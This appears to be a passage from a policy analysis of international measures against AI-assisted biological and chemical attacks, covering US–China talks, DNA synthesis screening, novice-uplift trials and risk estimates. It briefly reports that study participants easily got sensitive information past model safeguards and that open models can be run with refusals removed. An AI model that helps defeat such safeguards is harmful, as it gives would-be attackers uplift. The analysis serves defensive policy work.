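The leaders met again in Washington in September. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, a German Marshall Fund analysis written before the summit, advised readers to expect little, since earlier talks had mostly produced frustration and Trump had rejected calls to slow the development of advanced AI. The two sides reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*), but they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also planned a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid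 AI tensions*).

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. He said the dialogue would also help prevent misunderstandings, although American and Chinese interests would not always coincide. According to the same report, Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

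A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel's usefulness depends on those details. If a Chinese developer discovered that someone in the United States was using its model to plan an attack, a warning would help only if it quickly reached an official who could act on it.

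Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The meeting was friendly but came amid new disputes over advanced AI chips (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks, and according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation. The ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on.

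Bessent said the following day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This agreement covers armed forces' use of AI, so it would not apply to a private person who wanted to make a weapon. It resembles a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In both cases, each country promised to do something it probably intended to do anyway.

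Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way declaration. It commits the leaders to UN reform and to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not mention AI or biological or chemical weapons (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

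In the declaration, the leaders called state consent and the immunities of state officials "of paramount importance" and warned the International Criminal Court against abusing its jurisdiction. The criminal rules in the Harvard Sussex draft convention cover government scientists, so these three governments would probably resist it in its present form. A version limited to people acting without state authority would be easier to accept, though it would leave out anyone who worked on a government's secret programme.

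The record of 2026 therefore contains plans to talk, plans to warn each other and an informal understanding about military AI. Washington and Beijing have come closest to any of the candidate duties with their planned exchange on testing. Trump and Xi expected to meet once more in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where trade was likely to take up much of the agenda.

### What unofficial groups have agreed on

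Chinese and American experts outside government have gone further. After a series of unofficial ("Track II") talks, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) and NTI issued a joint statement calling on the international community to pursue mandatory screening of both nucleic acid orders and customers. The two organizations also want joint assessments of emerging biological risks, including those involving AI, and expert work on standards for overseeing life sciences research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

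The statement calls for screening rules "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". This wording lets each country write its own rules, which makes the proposal easier to accept but also allows weak rules. The statement does not set a minimum sequence length or specify whether governments should recognise each other's certificates.

CACDA is generally seen as close to China's foreign ministry, so its signature suggests, but does not prove, that mandatory screening crosses no official red line in Beijing. Neither CACDA nor the US-based NTI can commit its country's government.

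The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together prominent Chinese and Western scientists, are also unofficial. In a statement signed in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. This red line would forbid publishing any open-weight model that crossed it. The scientists agreed on a limit close to the one their governments are least likely to accept, while CACDA and NTI chose a measure that does not restrict AI developers.

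### Whether to discuss open-weight models at all

Experts disagree about whether official talks should deal with open models. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the US–China dialogue to be a regular exchange in which technical specialists from both sides share methods for finding and reducing a few well-defined risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons. In their view, the two countries should not bargain for concessions or aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms".

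MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave open-source policy out of the talks. Chinese developers publish nearly all their models, so Beijing would see pressure to stop as an attempt to use safety talks to hold back its industry. Washington would be asking for something its own policy rejects. But MacCarthy and Schonander welcome technical discussion of how to make open models more secure, a problem neither country has solved.

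They are cautious partly because AI talks between the United States and China in Geneva in May 2024 failed. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. They recommend that both governments now send senior officials along with people who understand the technology.

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, see open-weight models as among the most promising subjects for cooperation. Researchers anywhere can download a published model and check whether it meets a standard, so neither government has to trust the other or admit its inspectors. Both governments also want open models to succeed, and a disaster involving one could turn the public against all of them. They note that the main Western site for downloading models is banned in China, yet Chinese companies'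 models account for 41% of its downloads. A model can therefore spread widely even where a government blocks the platform that hosts it.

Loke and Casper also find more agreement between regulators than people usually assume. China's internet regulator has urged open-model developers to look harder for security flaws, and a research institute with government ties tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. The US government has tested Chinese models. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group that could later write shared standards for high-risk open models and might eventually discuss red lines.

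MacCarthy and Schonander agree with Loke and Casper that talks should begin with technical exchange rather than a treaty, but they differ over where the talks should lead. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines could come only after a long period of building trust. Loke and Casper would start working towards standards sooner, because rules that countries write separately become harder to align later.

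Loke and Casper are right that outsiders can check an open model, but only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about how Beijing would react to pressure. A working group could respect both points by comparing test methods and results, with the governments keeping publication decisions out of its mandate. Talks on DNA screening could go ahead separately, because they do not require the two countries to agree about open models.

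### How the duties compare

The table below rates each duty against the four tests of political acceptability and includes a restriction on model weights for comparison. The ratings in the four middle columns are inferences. The last column lists official acts, but rating the support they show as strong, moderate or weak is also a judgement.

| Duty | Leaves publication free | Burdens rivals equally | Can be checked without weights | National law is enough | Evidence of official support |
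|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DNA synthesis screening** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Moderate: US policy for federally funded buyers, an EU proposal and voluntary British guidance, but no national rule in China |
| **Checks on chemical sales and made-to-order molecules** | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Moderate: EU and British law covers some sales, and all five have accepted similar duties for drug precursors |
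| **Testing models and notifying governments** | Yes, if any waiting period is fixed | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mixed: EU law requires testing, while the US and China plan only to exchange methods |
| **Criminal rules that require knowledge** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong for the duties in Resolution 1540; weak for a duty to prosecute or extradite |
| **Weight restriction** | No | No | Partly | Yes | Weak: China has drafted export controls but promises automatic licences for open releases |

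The permanent members are most likely to accept criminal rules, largely because they have already accepted them. A new text that only repeated Resolution 1540 would be easy to agree on but would change little. There is much less support for the useful additions, which are a common standard for what a defendant must have known and a duty to prosecute or extradite foreign suspects. In 2016 the United States and Britain doubted that another treaty was needed, and the Shenzhen declaration suggests that the United States, Russia and China would all want to protect their officials.

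DNA screening best combines official backing with new content. Its main weakness as a candidate is that the evidence of support comes from the American and European side. China's position has to be inferred from the CACDA statement and from the fact that large Chinese manufacturers already screen orders. There is even less evidence of Russia's position. Moscow's objections would probably concern who controlled the list of sequences and who received the reports.

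Chemical checks have a firmer legal basis, but no permanent member has prioritized a new international duty on suppliers. Testing has attracted the most diplomatic attention this year, and both the United States and China seem willing to discuss methods. Accepting a binding duty would still be a large step, especially while the White House exempts American open models from its own voluntary testing plan.

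### A resolution, a treaty or parallel laws

A Council resolution would cover the most countries at once, including those that have never considered DNA screening. The permanent members could repeat what worked in 2004 by keeping the text short, leaving out penalties and adding a clause to protect what each of them values most. Such a resolution could have three operative parts:

1. It confirms that the criminal laws required by Resolution 1540 must apply whatever tools an offender uses.
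2. It obliges every state to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders and customers by a fixed date, with help for states that need it.
3. It states that nothing in the text restricts the publication of software or AI models.

The third part would reassure Beijing and Washington, and the other two parts could avoid the term "AI". But any permanent member can block the text for reasons unrelated to biology, such as a dispute over Ukraine. If each of the five had an 80% chance of accepting it and they decided independently, the chance that all five would accept would be about 33% (0.8⁵). In practice their decisions are not independent, and an attack or a near miss could move all five governments in the same direction, as the Khan affair helped to do in 2004.

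As a smaller step, the 1540 committee could name DNA screening as an effective practice. This would need no new resolution, because the Council has already asked the committee to identify effective practices that states can use voluntarily. It would give officials in many countries a concrete example of an "appropriate" control. It would not bind anyone, and it would still require consensus among the fifteen members.

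A treaty could go into more detail, defining the required state of mind for each crime, setting rules on extradition and establishing mutual recognition of certified suppliers. States that chose to join would also have less reason to complain that others had legislated for them. But the BWC talks show how long consensus can take, American ratification would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the countries with the weakest controls might never join.

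Parallel national laws are the most likely to come first, because no foreign government can veto them. The first phases of the American policy are already in force, and the European proposal is moving through the legislature. China could adopt a national screening rule without conceding anything to Washington. This fits the "parallel" approach that MacCarthy and Schonander take from the China specialist Matt Sheehan, in which each country acts for its own reasons and tells the other what it is doing. But governments can repeal such laws at will, and one country's rules may not match another's.

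The three routes can be used in sequence. If the United States, the European Union and China each required screening, their regulators could recognise one another's certificates and learn which requirements worked. The permanent members would then be asking other states to adopt a rule that most of the five already followed, which would partly answer India's objection. A Council resolution would then require little change at home for the permanent members, as was the case with Resolution 1540 in 2004.

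## How much biological and chemical risk would remain?

The duties would leave a substantial risk, and nobody can measure it precisely. By a simple estimate, DNA screening that met ambitious targets for 2030 would stop roughly a third to three-quarters of non-state attempts to make a biological weapon. It would stop fewer if attackers looked for suppliers that did not screen. Controls on chemical sales would probably stop a smaller share of chemical attacks, but those attacks are likely to kill far fewer people than biological ones. The remaining risk depends partly on how many more people AI enables to succeed.

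### What AI adds for a novice

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran between June and August 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructor. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

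Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant either. AI seemed to help most with growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so it could have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances.

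AI users tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. But their confidence in the models fell during the trial, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. It also made the work easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials and separating the stages. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

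AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

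This study has its own weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, while the other 47, who could program, worked on the computing tasks. Participants knew whether they had access to AI, and a few found some of the test questions online. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so people more skilled at using the models might have gained more.

The two results are compatible, because a person can know what to do without having the practical skill to do it. AI seems to have lowered the barrier to knowledge and design much more than the barrier to production. This favours controls on materials, which apply at the production stage, where novices still struggle.

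Both studies used models that are now old. The laboratory group began with OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, and gained access to GPT-5 after six weeks. Zhang and colleagues' participants used similar models. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, so anyone can probably now download a model as capable as those in the studies and run it with its refusals removed.

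Later models could help novices more by making fewer mistakes and by doing more of the computer work, so that a badly worded question matters less. The user would still have to do the physical work, unless an automated laboratory did it. Neither study tested trained biologists, who can judge a model's answers better than novices can. Hong and colleagues think this ability may be why AI has produced better results with trained researchers than with the novices in their study.

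### What forecasters expect

A trial can measure skill, but the risk of an attack also depends on how many people would try and what would happen if they succeeded. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

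That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. Tests with SecureBio, the nonprofit that also supplied questions for OpenAI's evaluation, showed that o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts may not represent their field. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that the institute invited about 1,500 people and only 46 completed the survey, a response rate of 3%. Invitees were told the survey would take 5 to 15 hours. People who already worried about the subject may have been more willing to spend that much time.

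In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the respondents knew the outcome of the laboratory trial. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

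After learning the results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey did not repeat the earlier one, although the institute told TIME it planned to question the original experts again.

The respondents' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. They did not expect such a result soon, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a trial with 2026 models and 11% in one held in 2030.

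These forecasts should carry limited weight. In the first survey, most participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, and in the second they overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, so it is unclear whether to adjust the forecasts up or down. The middle half of the initial answers in the second survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The second survey also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, and rules against misuse would do little to prevent such accidents.

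Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, looked only at deliberate epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. He estimated how many people have the skills, how many would try, how many would be caught, how often a release would spread and how many people would then die. His result was a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, or about 2,000 expected deaths a year. (Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, in nearly all of which nobody would die.)

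Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and also helped them plan an attack. The annual chance rose to about 1.0% and expected deaths to 14,000, before any new safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. These estimates are very uncertain, and Righetti's range for the second scenario was 0.15% to 13%. He also assumed far more practical help from AI than Hong and colleagues found.

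His model does show why skill and willingness should be considered together. If 10% of science graduates could make a virus but no more of them wanted to, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried but skills did not improve, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. With both changes, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. Even modest deterrence would therefore become more valuable as AI made viruses easier to make.

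### Screening without closed models

In the 2025 survey, experts also estimated the annual risk of an epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with two kinds of safeguard in force. The drop is encouraging, but part of it depends on keeping models closed.

One measure was a legal duty in major economies to screen synthetic DNA and RNA orders and the customers who place them. The other required the leading AI models to have closed weights and protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The Forecasting Research Institute's headline findings mention the jailbreaking protections but not the closed weights.

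If duties leave developers free to publish model weights, most of the second safeguard is lost. Companies could still protect the models they host, but an attacker could use a downloaded one instead. The 0.4% estimate is therefore too low for a world with screening and open weights. If closing the models would not itself increase the risk, the estimate for screening alone should be between 0.4% and 1.25%, depending on how much of the improvement comes from screening.

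| Share of the reduction due to screening | Annual risk with screening and open weights |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25% |
| A quarter | 1.04% |
| Half | 0.83% |
| Three-quarters | 0.61% |
| All | 0.40% |

The shares in the table are illustrative, and the two safeguards would affect each other. Without closed models, more attackers might get as far as placing an order, so screening would have more to catch, but they might also have had help avoiding detection. The starting point of 1.25% is pessimistic because it assumes that half of non-experts could succeed in the laboratory. The table is more useful for judging how much the duties give up than for predicting the risk in 2028.

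### How many attempts screening would stop

Another way to estimate the effect of screening is to multiply three quantities:

**Share of attempts stopped = share that need ordered DNA × share of suppliers that screen × share of dangerous orders that screening catches**

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) sets targets that can supply the last two. Its targets are for more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Monrad and colleagues, who work for the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio and helped to write these targets, want the industry to meet them by 2030.

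If every attempt needs an order, meeting both targets would stop 72% of attempts (1 × 0.8 × 0.9). If only half need one, it would stop 36%. Nobody knows the true share. It would differ between attackers, because someone with access to a well-stocked laboratory may not need to order anything.

The formula assumes that attackers choose suppliers at random. A careful attacker would look for a supplier that does not screen, and 80% coverage could do almost nothing to stop that person. The next table shows how quickly the estimate falls.

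| Share of attempts that need an order | All choose at random | Half find a supplier that does not screen | All find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 72% | 36% | 0% |
| **Half** | 36% | 18% | 0% |

The last column is too pessimistic, because some attackers would not know where to find an unscreened supplier and some of those suppliers would refuse to deal with a stranger. Inexperienced attackers, whom AI is supposed to help most, are also the most likely to make a mistake, so screening should work better against them than against professionals.

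The 80% target also counts companies, but the formula requires the share of orders. Suppose the ten largest of 100 suppliers fill 90% of orders. If the 80 suppliers that screen include all ten, they handle about 98% of orders. If they include none of the ten, they handle about 9%. The largest companies generally do screen, so the share of orders screened is probably higher than the share of companies that screen. This helps against a buyer who goes to a well-known supplier, but a determined attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

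The 90% target has a similar problem. It counts providers that pass a test, but a provider that passes may still miss some dangerous orders. It also makes sense only for companies that screen orders. And recognising a sequence does not stop an attack if the customer looks legitimate and the supplier ships the order.

An attacker may also try again. If each order has a 28% chance of getting through, someone who placed three separate orders at random would have a 63% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.72³). This assumes that nothing happens after a refusal, but if the supplier reports the first order and police act on it, the attacker may not get to place another. Monrad and colleagues consider passing warning signs to law enforcement an increasingly crucial addition to refusing orders.

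Their targets include what they call strategic ambiguity, meaning outsiders should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. Public lists of certified suppliers would help other governments verify compliance, but they conflict with this target because a company's absence would hint that it might let an order through. Governments could reduce the conflict by sharing detailed test results only with each other. The conflict would matter less as more suppliers gained certification.

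Both targets are well beyond what suppliers do now. In data from IBBIS, the international screening initiative, fewer than 10% of known suppliers had publicly identifiable screening. Monrad and colleagues say that technical advances over the past six months have made new protections necessary, and that screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped. Maintaining a 90% detection rate would therefore take constant work.

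Righetti estimates that the annual risk would be 1.0% once AI gives attackers substantial help. Screening would reduce that to 0.28% if it stopped 72% of attempts, 0.64% if it stopped 36%, and 0.82% if it stopped 18%. Even the lowest of these figures is nearly twice his estimate of 0.15% for the present. They also slightly overstate the benefit of screening, because his 1.0% estimate already assumes that existing defences would stop some attackers.

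### What the duties would not reach

Six broad classes of risk would remain even if states carried out every duty well.

| What stays uncovered | Why the duties miss it | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| **State programmes** | A government controls its own laboratories, suppliers and police | Inspections, intelligence and investigation of suspected treaty breaches |
| **Biological material obtained without synthesis** | There is no DNA order to check | Security and record-keeping where dangerous material is held |
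| **Equipment already in use** | New rules apply mainly to new machines | Registration and trade-ins |
| **Non-participating countries** | Local suppliers have no duty to screen | Bans on buying from them, access to larger markets and free screening tools |
| **Common toxic chemicals** | Lawful buyers are too numerous for close checks on each sale | Site security and reports of suspicious purchases |
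| **Models already published** | Nobody can recall the copies | Stronger controls on materials, and preparedness |

The duties are weakest against states. A state programme can hire experts, order materials through official laboratories and train or adapt its own models, so neither screening nor criminal law would impede it much. Because a state already has these resources, AI probably adds less to what it can do than to what a novice can. Righetti's estimates exclude state programmes, so they don't cover total biological risk.

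The gap left by non-participating countries may be the easiest to narrow, because the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) attributes the lack of screening at many foreign suppliers to cost. Free tools and market access would help with cost, but not with a government that protected a supplier for political reasons.

Some of the other gaps have so far attracted few people and little money. Monrad and colleagues could not identify anyone working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. Sentinel Bio is starting a separate programme on biological materials, contract research companies and automated laboratories. If it succeeds, fewer attackers will be able to avoid checks by choosing a route that needs no synthetic DNA.

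Models already in circulation include specialised biological tools, most of which lack safeguards. The most worrying ones may be few, since an investigation by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 tools as high-risk, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Governments could at least ask the developers of these tools to assess each one before publishing an improved version.

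AI design tools do not guarantee a working weapon. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes experiments in which AI-generated designs that got past screening software were not active enough in laboratory tests. Some protection therefore remains even when a tool is openly published, though better tools could reduce it.

An attacker needs only one workable route, so closing five of the six gaps would not remove five-sixths of the risk. Some attackers would give up when their preferred route closed, and others would switch to the one that remained. Closing gaps helps most against people with few alternatives, which again means novices and people working alone.

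### Biological risk and chemical risk

Biological attacks by terrorists have been rare and have killed few people. Righetti cites a study that counted nine deaths between 1970 and 2019. An attack with an agent that does not spread from person to person would probably remain limited. He calculates that exceeding 1,000 deaths a year would take more than ten such attacks, each killing over 100 people.

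An epidemic is different because the attacker does not have to reach each victim. Righetti assumes that an engineered epidemic that took hold would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. He bases this on natural epidemics, since no terrorist has caused an epidemic. On that assumption, reducing the annual chance of such an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 2,500 expected deaths a year. Experts disagree about whether a lone attacker could find a suitable virus, so this part of the risk may be much smaller or much larger than his estimate.

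Chemical attacks are more likely than biological ones in any given year, because toxic chemicals are easier to obtain and an attacker does not have to keep anything alive. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both kinds of weapon. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, while its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

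Chemical attacks are usually smaller in scale than biological ones because a chemical does not reproduce. One attack as deadly as Tokyo's each year would kill fewer than 20 people annually, compared with the 2,000 expected deaths in Righetti's present-day estimate for epidemics. States have killed far more people with chemicals. Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000. Industrial accidents have also killed thousands, so the security of large chemical sites matters even if most attackers could never manage an attack on that scale.

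There is less evidence on how much AI adds to chemical risk. Both novice studies concerned biology, and Amazon's study did not confirm a material improvement in novices' plans for chemical weapons. The OPCW's experts found that AI can help with planning production, but this could matter less if many attackers choose chemicals that are already on sale.

By the same formula, checks on chemical sales would probably catch fewer attempts than DNA screening. If 40% of attackers needed to buy something the rules cover, 80% of sellers complied and sellers recognised half of the dangerous buyers, the rules would stop 16% of attempts (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, but the real ones are all likely to be lower than for DNA, because the rules would cover only some chemicals and sellers would have to judge the buyer more than the product.

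A government should not use one figure for both biological and chemical risk. Chemical incidents are common enough to compare over time, so it can judge chemical controls partly by results, such as arrests and attacks prevented. Engineered epidemics are too rare for that. If the annual risk were 0.3% without a screening law, the chance of a decade with no engineered epidemic would be 97%, so the absence of one in the ten years after the law took effect would be almost no evidence that it worked.

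### Can preparedness carry the remainder?

Since published models cannot be recalled and attackers can avoid some checks, one response is to concentrate on limiting the harm. Preparedness includes monitoring for outbreaks, developing vaccines and treatments quickly, and storing protective equipment. Its great advantage over the other measures is that it works whether an outbreak came from a terrorist, a state, a laboratory accident or an animal. The danger of natural pandemics alone would justify much of the cost.

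Preparedness also requires little cooperation from rival governments. A country can monitor its wastewater or store respirators without inspecting anyone's models or reaching an agreement with China or the United States on open weights.

Early detection is especially valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 20 days earlier has doubled four fewer times and is one-sixteenth the size. Health workers may still be able to trace and isolate contacts at that stage. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers present outbreak detection too reactive and recommends earlier detection alongside universal DNA screening.

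Vaccines take months to develop and distribute. Regulators first authorised a thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. By then the official death toll was around 1.5 million. Faster development would have saved many of those people, but making and delivering the doses would still have taken time. Protective equipment can help during part of that delay because it works before anyone has identified the virus, but only if hospitals and essential workers already have it.

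Preparedness for chemical attacks is different because victims may need treatment within minutes or hours, which leaves no time to develop a countermeasure or detect a gradual spread. Trained emergency crews, antidotes in local hospitals and decontamination equipment can save lives, but only near the places that have them. The CWC entitles members to request assistance if someone attacks or threatens them with chemical weapons. International help would usually arrive after the first victims had died or recovered, though it could still matter in a longer conflict.

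A simple calculation shows how prevention and preparedness combine for biological risk. Suppose preparedness halves the deaths from any epidemic.

| Measures in place | Expected deaths remaining |
|---|---|
| Preparedness alone | 50% |
| Screening that stops 36% of attempts | 64% |
| Screening that stops 72% of attempts | 28% |
| Preparedness and 36% screening | 32% |
| Preparedness and 72% screening | 14% |

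Imperfect screening with preparedness does almost as well here as screening that meets both of its 2030 targets, which is a good reason to fund preparedness even if negotiations on screening go well. But preparedness alone still leaves half the deaths, or 1.25 million in an epidemic that would otherwise have killed 2.5 million. The 50% reduction is also an assumption, and an attacker might try to make an outbreak harder to contain than a natural one.

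Preparedness lapses easily because equipment expires and governments cut budgets after several quiet years. It also protects people unequally, since rich countries can usually buy vaccines first. The International Health Regulations already require almost every state to be able to detect and report serious outbreaks, but many governments have never fully met that standard. Helping them meet it would reduce the remaining biological risk without any agreement on AI.
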